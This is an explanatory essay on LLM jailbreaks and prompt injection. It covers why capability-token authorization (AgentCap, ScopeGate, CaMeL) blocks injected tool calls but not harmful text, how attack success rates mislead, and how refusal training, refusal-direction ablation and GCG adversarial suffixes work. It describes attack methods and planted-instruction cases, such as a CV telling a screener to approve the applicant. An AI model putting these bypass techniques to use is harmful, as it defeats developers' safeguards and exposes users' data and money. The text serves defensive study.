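# Why authorization controls do not stop jailbreaks, and what the other layers of defense must do

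## Refusal and permission are two different controls

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as a request for working malware. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model, or the filters around it, allow what the developer meant to block. It can be a string of odd characters at the end of a question, or a long, friendly conversation that drifts toward a forbidden subject.

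A chatbot only returns text, so a successful jailbreak gives the user text that the developer did not want them to have. An agent is a model connected to tools. Some of the text it produces is a tool call, a structured request to send an email or delete a file, which the software around the model carries out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, lists files, commands, network connections and stored data that outlasts the task as things an agent can reach this way. The harm from a jailbreak therefore depends heavily on the setting. Kumari's newspaper primer *Explained* (November 2026) notes that a jailbreak alone does not mean that anyone has hacked a company or stolen its data, because the result depends on what the model can access.

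Whether an agent's model complies with a request depends on refusal, the model's learned tendency to decline. Authorization determines whether a particular party may perform a particular action on a particular resource, and ordinary software can decide this without the model. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) argues that agents commonly merge the two. An agent often holds credentials that stay valid for a whole session, so once the model has picked an action, no other component has to approve it. The paper proposes a structural defense, a rule that code outside the model enforces whatever the model outputs.

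A rule of that kind can stop a payment, but it cannot block a paragraph of dangerous instructions, because the user receives the text without any tool call.

### Who is working against whom

The developer trains the model and sets the rules for what it should refuse. An operator builds a product on the model, such as a bank's support assistant, and a user types into that product. In its outline of the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic calls itself, operators and users the model's "principals" and says Claude has to balance its helpfulness among them. An agent also retrieves web pages, emails and documents written by third parties. These people have no authority over the agent, but their words reach the model in the same stream of text as the user's.

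In a jailbreak the user works against the developer, while in a prompt injection a third party works against the user by planting instructions in something the agent will read. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) makes the same distinction and adds that jailbreaks mostly aim to elicit content that is harmful to the public, while prompt injections harm particular users, for instance by leaking their private data or deleting their files.

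*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a collected series of blog posts, gives two good examples. One is a request for a dangerous recipe, disguised as a bedtime story that a grandmother used to tell. The other is an email from a stranger that tells a personal assistant to search the inbox for the latest sales figures and forward them to him. A detector trained on jailbreaks may well catch the bedtime story and pass the email. Forwarding sales figures is not forbidden in itself, and users ask for such things every day, but this request is wrong because it came from a stranger.

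Sources use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" differently. Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, defines it by how the application is built, with a trusted prompt from the developer and untrusted input joined in one string. By that definition, a user who gets a translation app to answer like a pirate has performed a prompt injection, though no third party is involved. Pillar Security, a vendor, notes that two widely used threat catalogs, OWASP's list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. For choosing a defense, sorting attacks by whether the attacker is the user or a third party is more useful, because authorization depends on whose permissions are being used, and a jailbreaking user may already have every permission the attack needs.

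Attackers can use the same techniques for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model improves its prompts from feedback on how well they worked, against one defense meant for jailbreaks and another meant for prompt injections. Willison makes the same point about GCG, an automated search for character strings that defeat refusal. Those strings can also break defenses against prompt injection, especially defenses that rely on a model to spot the attack. So a defender cannot tell from a technique's name which party is attacking or which control should stop it.

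### Four layers of defense

Safety training changes the model itself. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of responses to train the model further. In Anthropic's variant, as Fortune (2026) describes it, the model critiques and revises its own responses against written principles. The trained model's only input is the text of the conversation, and it either answers or refuses. Training changes how likely the model is to refuse but does not guarantee a refusal.

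A guardrail classifier blocks harmful inputs or outputs as they occur. It is either a separate model or a detector that reads the main model's internal signals. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers examine prompts and responses. OpenAI is developing a detector of internal signals that, according to Kumari, can interrupt a response and block tool calls. A classifier's decisions are also learned and probabilistic, so it lets some harmful exchanges through and blocks some harmless ones.

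Moderation monitors accounts over time. Software scores messages against a usage policy, usually with a learned model, and staff or fixed procedures then review or close the accounts involved. Moderation can detect a pattern that no single exchange reveals, but often only after the user has received the text.

Authorization determines whether a proposed action runs. Its inputs are the tool, the arguments, the session, and in some systems the provenance of each argument, which is a record of where the value came from. It applies a rule written in advance, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same result.

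The difference between a learned answer and a fixed one matters most when an attacker can try again. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. With one try per request, none of their three scoring methods found a success. They then made each request 100 times, at their software's default randomness setting. Their strictest-looking method, a second language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, now counted successes on half of the requests. The 50% figure is uncertain because some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic and nobody had validated the scoring model against human labels, but the increase is still hard to dismiss. A model that refuses a request once may answer it on a later try.

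Willison objects to learned filters because a motivated attacker will keep trying until he finds the 1% of attacks they miss, and in application security "99% is a failing grade". A fixed rule gives the same result however often an attacker retries. But a badly written rule fails every time, and silently, because the software is following its configuration. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao concede that their system cannot make up for a policy that is too permissive or trusts the wrong source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that verifying whether a formal policy captures what the user and the system's owner actually wanted is an open research problem.

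### The confused deputy, and two meanings of "capability"

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs and approve candidates for interview. One applicant hides text in his CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve him. He has no authority to approve anyone, but the software does, and it uses that authority on his behalf. The post recommends thinking of such systems as confused deputies, which are programs that a less privileged party steers into misusing their own privileges.

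The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at a commercial time-sharing company. The company let its compiler write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

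Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not indicate which one it was using at a given moment. Patching the rules made them more complicated, and by his last count the conditions for opening a file needed fourteen logical operators. He preferred to use capabilities, objects that each identify a resource and grant permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it one for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

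Language models make the problem harder. David C observes that a model does not distinguish internally between instructions and data, since both are text from which it predicts the next piece, and he concludes that models are "inherently confusable". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. He mainly emphasizes safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the recruiter's software could not approve anyone while it was reading an applicant's CV.

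Authorization controls don't help much against a user who wants forbidden text for himself. He is not using anyone else's authority, so the controls have none to take away.

The word "capability" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. In Hardy's tradition, and in AgentCap, a capability is a permission, and a capability token is an unforgeable, limited permission to perform one kind of action on one resource. In most writing about AI safety, a capability is something a model is able to do, such as write an exploit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, uses the word in this second sense. Kumari reports that its framework for rating jailbreaks scores the "capability gain" from each one. A system can have a very able model and very few capability tokens, or a weak model and many tokens.

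### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers report how well attacks and defenses do as an attack success rate. The name suggests the share of attempts that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that in jailbreak studies it usually means the share of harmful requests on which the attack worked, and studies differ on how many tries each request gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

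1 − (1 − p)^K

When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% with one try to about 60% with 90 tries and about 98% with 392, even though the attack has not improved.

The number 392 comes from an earlier study's comparison, which reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG on the same model, and concluded that its method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% was based on 392 responses per request and the 31% on one. They also ran 160 undisguised requests on Llama 2-7B, 50 times each with the randomness set very high, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In the study that compiled those requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but simply repeating a request seems to compete well with most of the more elaborate methods.

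An evaluation also needs a way to decide which replies count as successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and scored them in several ways. Counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave a success rate of 96.0%, while the model that scored specificity and convincingness gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one of the three models tested and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

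Even a judge with the same overall accuracy on two systems can make one of them look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% reports 60% for the first. If its rates on the second system are 76% and 16%, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases.

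The requests vary as well. One "harmful" item in the set of 160 asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten items filed under political activities. Nasr and colleagues tested each of twelve defenses largely on the benchmark its own designers had used, and they warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defenses.

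Studies of agents count a different event. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat an attack as successful only when the action the attacker wanted is executed. If the model fully complies with a planted instruction and proposes the attacker's payment, but the authorization check blocks it, the attack counts as a failure.

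## AgentCap: what a capability token can and cannot refuse

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao include part of a banking policy in their description of AgentCap. The policy's rule for sending money illustrates how the system handles a call. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to pay a plumber and types in the plumber's account number. The model checks the balance, then proposes a call to the send_money tool with that recipient and an amount.

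The model can reach the tool only through a wrapper for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside software. The wrapper passes the proposed call to a policy engine, along with a declared intent, which is a short label for the call's purpose. The engine, which is ordinary code, looks up the rule that the bank's developers wrote for this tool.

| Field in the rule | Value | Effect |
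| --- | --- | --- |
| Action and resource | write, on the account's transfers | The permission covers this kind of action on this resource only |
| Permitted intents | pay_bill, send_payment | The call must declare one of these two labels |
| Trust | at least 0.8 | An agent whose trust score has dropped after suspicious behavior gets no token |
| Prerequisite | get_balance | The agent must already hold a valid token for reading the balance |
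| Lifetime | 30 seconds | The token then expires |
| Budget | 1 | The token is good for a single call |
| Exclusion group | financial_write | Other rules can forbid an agent to hold this permission together with certain others |
| Bound parameter | recipient | The recipient must have acceptable provenance |

The engine issues a token only if seven conditions all hold:

- The agent is not in a sandbox, where AgentCap puts agents after repeated suspicious outcomes.
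- The requested permission exists in the catalog.
- The protected arguments, here the recipient, have acceptable provenance.
- The declared intent is on the rule's list.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent holds valid tokens for all prerequisites in the same session.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds in that session.

If any condition fails, the engine denies the call, logs the reason and returns it to the agent, which can then look for a permitted way to do the task.

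Much of AgentCap's protection against prompt injection comes from the provenance condition. Policy authors mark the user's instruction and some application-controlled fields as trusted, and they mark free-form text from tools and documents as untrusted. AgentCap records the source of each value. Suppose the description of an old transaction contains a planted instruction to pay a different account. The model may follow it and propose the payment with a valid intent. The engine still denies the call, because the recipient's account number appears only in untrusted text. If the customer had typed that number, the engine would accept it, even though it also appears in the planted text.

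This rule also blocks some reasonable requests from honest customers. If a customer writes "Pay the account on the attached invoice," the account number comes from a document, so the engine will deny the payment unless the policy author has marked that field of the invoice as trusted.

When all seven conditions hold, the engine writes a capability token and signs it with Ed25519, a standard digital signature scheme. The token includes the agent, the session, the action, the resource, the declared intent, the expiry time and the number of calls allowed. The agent presents it to the authorization gateway, a separate program that sits in front of the tool. The gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, that it has calls left, that it belongs to this agent, and that its action and resource match the call. The gateway forwards the call to the bank's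 software only if every check passes. The researchers measured a median time of less than 0.2 milliseconds for each of these steps.

The token's thirteen fields do not include the recipient or the amount. The engine checks the recipient's provenance before it issues the token, but the gateway then compares only the action and the resource. So the guarantee about arguments seems to depend on the wrapper forwarding exactly the call it submitted for approval. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list the wrapper among the components they trust.

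### Passing a permission to another agent

Some assistants consist of several agents, such as a supervisor that hands parts of a task to workers. In AgentCap a supervisor can give a worker a token derived from its own. If a, r, b, e and d are the action, resource, call budget, expiry time and remaining delegation depth of the supervisor's token, and the same letters with a prime belong to the worker's, the worker's token is valid only when

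a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d

A supervisor whose payment token has one call and 20 seconds left can therefore pass on one call and at most 20 seconds. The supervisor can't turn permission to read a balance into permission to send money. The delegation depth has to fall at every step, so the chain eventually ends. The banking policy allows at most three steps between supervisor and worker agents.

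Each delegating agent signs the token it passes on. When the worker presents its token, the software follows the chain back to the token that the policy engine issued, checking each token's signature, limits and revocation status. Revoking the supervisor's token therefore disables the worker's. Agents can still exchange messages freely, but messages don't grant permissions. In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated permission or reuse one in an unrelated session.

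### How well it works against injected instructions

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume an adversary who controls retrieved content, tool outputs or messages between agents, and uses them to make the model propose the wrong calls. They trust the policy engine, the wrapper, the gateway, the signing keys and the policy itself, but not the model. They also trust the user, because the provenance check compares everything else against the user's instruction.

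AgentCap was tested on two public benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel booking, Slack and an office workspace. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked instances, in which some tool output contains a planted instruction. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked instances, in which the attack aims either to cause direct harm or to steal data. The attack success rates below count only actions that the agent carried out.

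| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with | Change in task completion with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | −5.9 points |

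These are large reductions, and on AgentDojo they cost little useful work under attack. The InjecAgent losses are harder to shrug off.

Each figure comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Because of sampling error, the true attack success rate could also be above zero even where no attack succeeded. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a study of a different defense, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) also observed no successes in 949 attacked instances, and they calculate a 95% confidence interval that reaches up to 0.4%. That result was for GPT-5.5 with no structural defense, and they warn against reading it as general robustness because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for a newer model. The AgentCap evaluation also uses the benchmarks' attacks unchanged, and it includes no adaptive attacker who knows the policy and tries to get around it.

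Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao sort the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o into three groups. In the first, the attacker chose an argument that the policy did not protect. In the second, the planted value arrived through a field that the policy author had forgotten to label. A better policy could close both gaps. Attacks in the third group aimed only to produce a text response, without any tool action, and the researchers say a monitor at the tool boundary cannot see these. AgentCap could not stop this kind of attack on GPT-5.4 either, but none of them worked, so the zeros must be partly due to the model.

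The researchers wrote the policies from the descriptions of the tools and user tasks, then froze them before the evaluation. That is fair, and a bank would also write its policy with typical requests in mind. But real customers would ask for things the policy's writer had not seen beforehand, so I expect AgentCap to block more legitimate work there than it did on the benchmarks.

Letting a model write the policy doesn't look like an easy solution. Progent, an earlier system in which the same model generates the rules at runtime, completed 68.0% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap. Its rules often restricted arguments to values the model had anticipated from the task, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

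### A jailbroken bank assistant

If the customer is the attacker, he can talk to the bank's assistant until the model stops refusing and does whatever he asks, without planting anything in a document. AgentCap decides whether to allow a request based on the agent, the action, the resource, the arguments, their provenance and the session state. The outcome therefore depends on what he wants the assistant to do.

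**He wants harmful text.** He asks for a convincing message that appears to come from the bank's fraud department. He plans to send it to other people so that they will read him their login codes. The model writes the message. Writing a reply involves no tool call, so the wrapper has nothing to submit and the policy engine never runs. AgentCap logs authorization decisions, so its log contains no trace of the exchange.

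**The customer wants a harmful action that he is entitled to take.** He gives the assistant an account number and tells it to send a payment there for stolen card details. A model with its refusals intact would probably decline, but the jailbroken one checks the balance and proposes the payment. The permission is in the catalog, the intent is pay_bill, the prerequisite is met, and the recipient comes from the customer's own instruction, which is about as trusted as a source can be. So the engine signs a token and the money leaves the account.

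It would be odd to call this a malfunction, since the customer could make the same payment in the bank's app without being asked what it was for. The assistant adds little to his power here because a payment is a narrow action. But if the tool runs arbitrary code, a user's own authority permits a great deal, and most of the harm can come from the skill the model contributes.

**The attacker wants something outside the grant.** He tells the model that he is a branch manager and asks it to raise his transfer limit. The model accepts the claim and proposes the call. If the policy doesn't give this agent permission to raise limits, the engine denies the request. A more convincing story wouldn't change the result, because the engine doesn't receive the story.

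In this last case, authorization does help against a jailbreak, but only if the bank scoped the grant correctly. An AgentCap token names an agent and a session but has no field for the customer. If the assistant had permission to read every account balance at the bank, a customer could talk it into reading his neighbor's balance, and the request would get a valid token, making the assistant a confused deputy for its own user. The bank has to limit each session to one customer's accounts, and AgentCap will enforce that limit only if it is written into the policy or the tools behind AgentCap.

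The declared intent is the only input that concerns purpose, but the model supplies it, so it can't be relied on to catch the payment for stolen card details. In the AgentDojo tests, the researchers even added the list of permitted intents to the tool description that the model reads, so the model could pick one that would be accepted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say clearly that the label is not evidence of good intentions. They use it to tie each token to a purpose that the policy approved in advance, which limits the reuse of tokens. If a jailbroken model declares pay_bill, the engine can't show that the label is false, since the customer does want to pay someone.

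### Could answering itself require permission?

The bank could respond by treating answering as an action. The model would have to call a tool, such as send_reply, before the customer saw any text, and the policy engine would check that call like any other.

The bank could build this without much trouble, but somebody would have to write the rule. The agent is the bank's assistant, the action is a reply, and the resource is the customer's own chat window, where he is entitled to receive replies. The only other argument is a string of text. That text could explain to a worried customer why the bank blocked a suspicious payment, or it could explain how to get a fraudulent payment past the same checks. Every other field is identical in the two cases, and the two texts may share many sentences. Provenance doesn't separate them either, because the model wrote both in response to a trusted user's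 question. Allowing one and denying the other requires judging what the text means and what it is for.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put this in formal terms. They write O for the set of objectives that an agent may pursue, and H_p for a function that takes the user's prompt p and returns the objective behind it. A jailbreak is then a prompt for which

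H_p(p) ∉ O

AgentCap gives the example of an authenticated researcher who asks a biology agent for help with a weapon. The check on who gave the instruction succeeds because the researcher is who he claims to be, and only the check on the objective fails.

Siu and colleagues define H_p as an ideal for measuring real systems against, as cryptographers do with a perfect protocol, and they expect real systems to approximate such functions with heuristics or learned models. They also observe that developers typically set the boundary of O through RLHF or similar training. A rule for send_reply would therefore have to use a learned model to judge meaning, and the bank would have a guardrail classifier behind a permission check. The classifier may well be worth having, but it would still make mistakes, and the signature on the token would not make its output more reliable.

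Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, observe that CaMeL, a structural defense from Google DeepMind, does not inspect the agent's final output. An instruction planted in a document could therefore pass through a summary to a human reader, who might act on it. They recommend auditing every response for suspicious links, phrases that try to override instructions, and contradictions with the task. To support this, they cite language models that detect contradictions with over 90% accuracy on a standard benchmark, so their audit would also be a learned filter.

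The reply is partly right, though, because fixed rules can govern text when the harm doesn't depend on what the text means. A bank could limit its assistant to a list of approved answers, and no jailbreak could make it send anything else, although few people would like using it. A rule can also stop one customer's data from reaching another. Siu and colleagues call this property data isolation, and their example of a violation is a cooking assistant that mentions one user's grocery budget to a different user. Software can block that without interpreting the text if the data is reliably labeled. A provider can also use identity to decide who gets access to a more capable model. None of these rules can distinguish helpful advice from harmful advice to the same customer on the same subject.

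### Other places to put the boundary

AgentCap accepts any recipient that the user names. ScopeGate, a similar gate between model and tools, has stricter rules about the values in a tool call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, built it after examining three public toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can see, but by default none has a fixed check on the values in each call before the tool runs. A toolkit can therefore confirm that an account number has the right format and then pay that account, whoever owns it.

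ScopeGate allows a tool call only if the operator has listed the tool, any restricted arguments are on an approved list, any amount of money is a real number under a ceiling, and any call with side effects carries a key that prevents accidental repetition. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default path changed the payout account to the attacker's, while ScopeGate denied the same call.

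AgentCap's policy language has no field for a maximum amount, and the rule for send_money protects only the recipient. ScopeGate could refuse a payment above the ceiling, or to an account that is not on the list, even when the jailbreaking customer himself asks for it. However, he also can't pay a new plumber until someone adds the plumber to the list, and a harmful payment to an approved account for a permitted sum still goes through.

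Mellafe Zuvic also insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even when someone drafts it offline. Otherwise the text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule for judging it. That would exclude Progent's generated policies. Rules written by people can still contain mistakes. An early version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value in many programming languages, because the test for whether it exceeded the ceiling returned false. After the fix, none of 48 prepared bypass attempts succeeded, and neither did any of the 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each denial and had 40 rounds to adapt. Forty rounds is a small number, and Mellafe Zuvic presents the result as evidence about this attacker only. He also states that ScopeGate does not guarantee safe natural-language outputs.

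Risk-Aware Causal Gating acts earlier than AgentCap and ScopeGate, which judge a call after the model proposes it. It hides dangerous tools until the task needs them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes each tool by the facts it requires and produces. Software then searches for the most efficient sequence of tools from the current state to the user's goal, penalizing risky ones, and shows the model only the next tool in that sequence. An assistant asked to summarize an email never sees the tool for sending one. If the task involves sending, the tool appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

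In AgentCap's tests with seven models, planted instructions triggered a high-risk call in 25% of trials when the software hid tools the task didn't need but didn't check authorization. When the software also required authorization, the rate was zero for every model. That result is nearly guaranteed by the design, since a model can't call a tool that isn't there, and the 25% reflects how many shortcut tasks the researchers put in their benchmark. A more interesting test let the planted text forge the confirmation, and the rate returned to 25%.

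Iyer and Suresh Babu assume that the attacker cannot change the user's goal, and they say their system does not prevent misuse of a tool after legitimate authorization. But in a jailbreak, the user sets the goal. If he asks the assistant to send a threatening email, the email-sending tool is on the most efficient path to that goal, and the system will show it to the model as soon as someone has confirmed the recipient.

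CaMeL trusts the user's request most explicitly of all. A privileged model receives the request and writes a short program to carry it out, but has no access to the contents of emails or documents. A quarantined model reads those contents and extracts values from them, but has no tools. Willison proposed this division in 2023, and Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that his version had a flaw. If a user asks the system to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder, the email can't add a step to the program, but it can trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Because the address came from an email, a policy can deny the call or require the user's approval.

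All of this protects the program that the privileged model wrote from the user's request, and it assumes the request can be trusted. Tallam and Miller object that an attacker can get text into the request itself, for instance by tricking an employee into pasting it. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can also happen when one CaMeL agent calls another. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. An orchestrating agent had the records summarized and put the summary into its request to a second agent, which was supposed to post it on Slack. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address, even though both agents had followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate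 channels.

A jailbreaking user needs no such detour, because the privileged model reads his words directly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case, in which the user was careless and hurried but not malicious. A colleague had told him on the phone that a workstation might have been compromised. The user asked a security assistant to cut the machine off from the network and, because time was short, to skip the required approval. The model wrote a plan that did so. A simplified version of CaMeL allowed the plan because it checked for untrusted values in calls to only two tools, and the tool for isolating a machine was not one of them.

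CaMeLoT adds a check on the whole plan before any tool runs, and it rejected this plan and the bad plans in the three other tests of this kind. The tests deliberately used rules that CaMeL can't naturally express, so the results are weak evidence of how often CaMeL would fail in practice. CaMeLoT rejected this plan because one rule required human approval before anyone isolates a machine. That rule applied to the user as much as to a stranger's email, and the software could enforce it without assessing the phone call.

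## GCG: adversarial suffixes against trained refusal

A customer who wants the bank's assistant to stop refusing can argue with it or paste in a string of characters that a program has found. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the best-known such program. It targets refusal itself, so its success depends on how safety training changed the model.

### What safety training changes

In RLHF, people compare a model's responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people will prefer. In OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Further training then adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

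E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

x is a prompt, y is a response that the model π generates, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E is the average over prompts and responses. π₀ is a fixed reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, explains that because reward models are imperfect, a language model trained without the penalty may drift into nonsense that scores well.

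The review also notes that training with this penalty resembles Bayesian inference. The original model supplies the starting probabilities, and the reward shifts them. In the ideal case the result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the original model answers a harmful request 60% of the time and declines otherwise, and the reward for declining is higher by 5β. The odds of an answer fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so the trained model answers about 1% of the time. The exponential is never zero, so this objective can make an answer very unlikely but can't remove the model's ability to write it. The probability also depends on x, which the attacker writes.

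### Refusal in the opening words

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These are unrelated to AgentCap's capability tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training at the time mostly changed the first few tokens of a model's response.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that when the chat version of Llama 2-7B was given 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the original Llama 2-7B, which had no safety training, to start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share GPT-4 judged harmful from 68.6% to 2.1%. With Google's Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Models learn from ordinary text that people who start a sentence with an apology rarely go on to give detailed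 instructions, so safety training only has to teach them to open with a refusal.

Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models produced harmful content in more than half of cases, up from almost none.

This is probably because the RLHF objective averages the reward over responses that the model itself writes. Once nearly all of its responses to harmful requests begin with a refusal, training almost never includes one that starts helpfully, so it does little to change how the model continues after such a start. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, which often made the model harder to jailbreak.

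Newer training methods can make refusal extend deeper into a response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimization, which trains on people's comparisons of responses without a separate reward model. That figure is an average over three models and covers the 20th to 100th tokens of a response. The 2024 results therefore don't necessarily describe a current commercial model.

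### A direction inside the model

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over harmful instructions and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is a vector, and its direction turned out to control refusal in all 13 open chat models they studied. If r̂ is that vector scaled to length one, they removed the direction from an activation h by computing

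h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

Removing the direction made the models answer most of the harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The edit did little other damage. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, down from 79.9%. But scores on a truthfulness test consistently fell by a few points, perhaps because it covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models refuse. This is good evidence that the forbidden answers were still available after safety training.

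A single direction doesn't fully explain refusal, though. With the direction removed, Llama 2-7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests on one benchmark, but with only 22.6% when it also had its default system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering a model along any of them had similar effects. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates harmfulness from refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while the model's activations still mark the request as harmful.

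The basic method still works on some newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used it on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small, open models. Arditi and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to the leading proprietary models.

### How the search works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG a year before these explanations appeared. It leaves the user's request x unchanged and looks for a suffix s that makes a compliant opening y*, such as "Sure, here is", as likely as possible:

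minimize over s: −log p(y* | x, s)

GCG's objective covers only a compliant opening, not the harmful answer itself. If refusal depends mostly on how the response opens, that opening is usually enough for the model to continue with the answer.

The search is hard because text comes in discrete pieces, called tokens. Each position in the suffix can hold any of the tens of thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and testing each replacement exactly requires running the model. A single gradient calculation roughly estimates how every replacement would change the objective. The program shortlists the promising replacements, tests a sample of them exactly, keeps the best and repeats. Adding up the objective over many requests and several models produces one suffix that works on all of them. Calculating gradients requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so an outsider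 can run GCG directly only on models whose weights are public.

Arditi and colleagues studied how one such suffix affected the internal activity of Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model. Across 128 harmful instructions, the suffix suppressed the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length did not. The components that normally contribute most to refusal shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix. They tested only one model and one suffix, so other suffixes may work differently.

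### Results in 2023 and since

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply with the request. GCG searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 requests and succeeded on 99 with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and on 56 with Llama 2-7B. A single suffix optimized on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 other requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. Because the shared suffix did better than the individual ones on Llama 2, many of the individual failures probably came from searches that got stuck.

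The surprise was how well the suffixes transferred to commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have. They tested 388 requests.

| Model | No attack | Best short suffix | At least one of several suffixes works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

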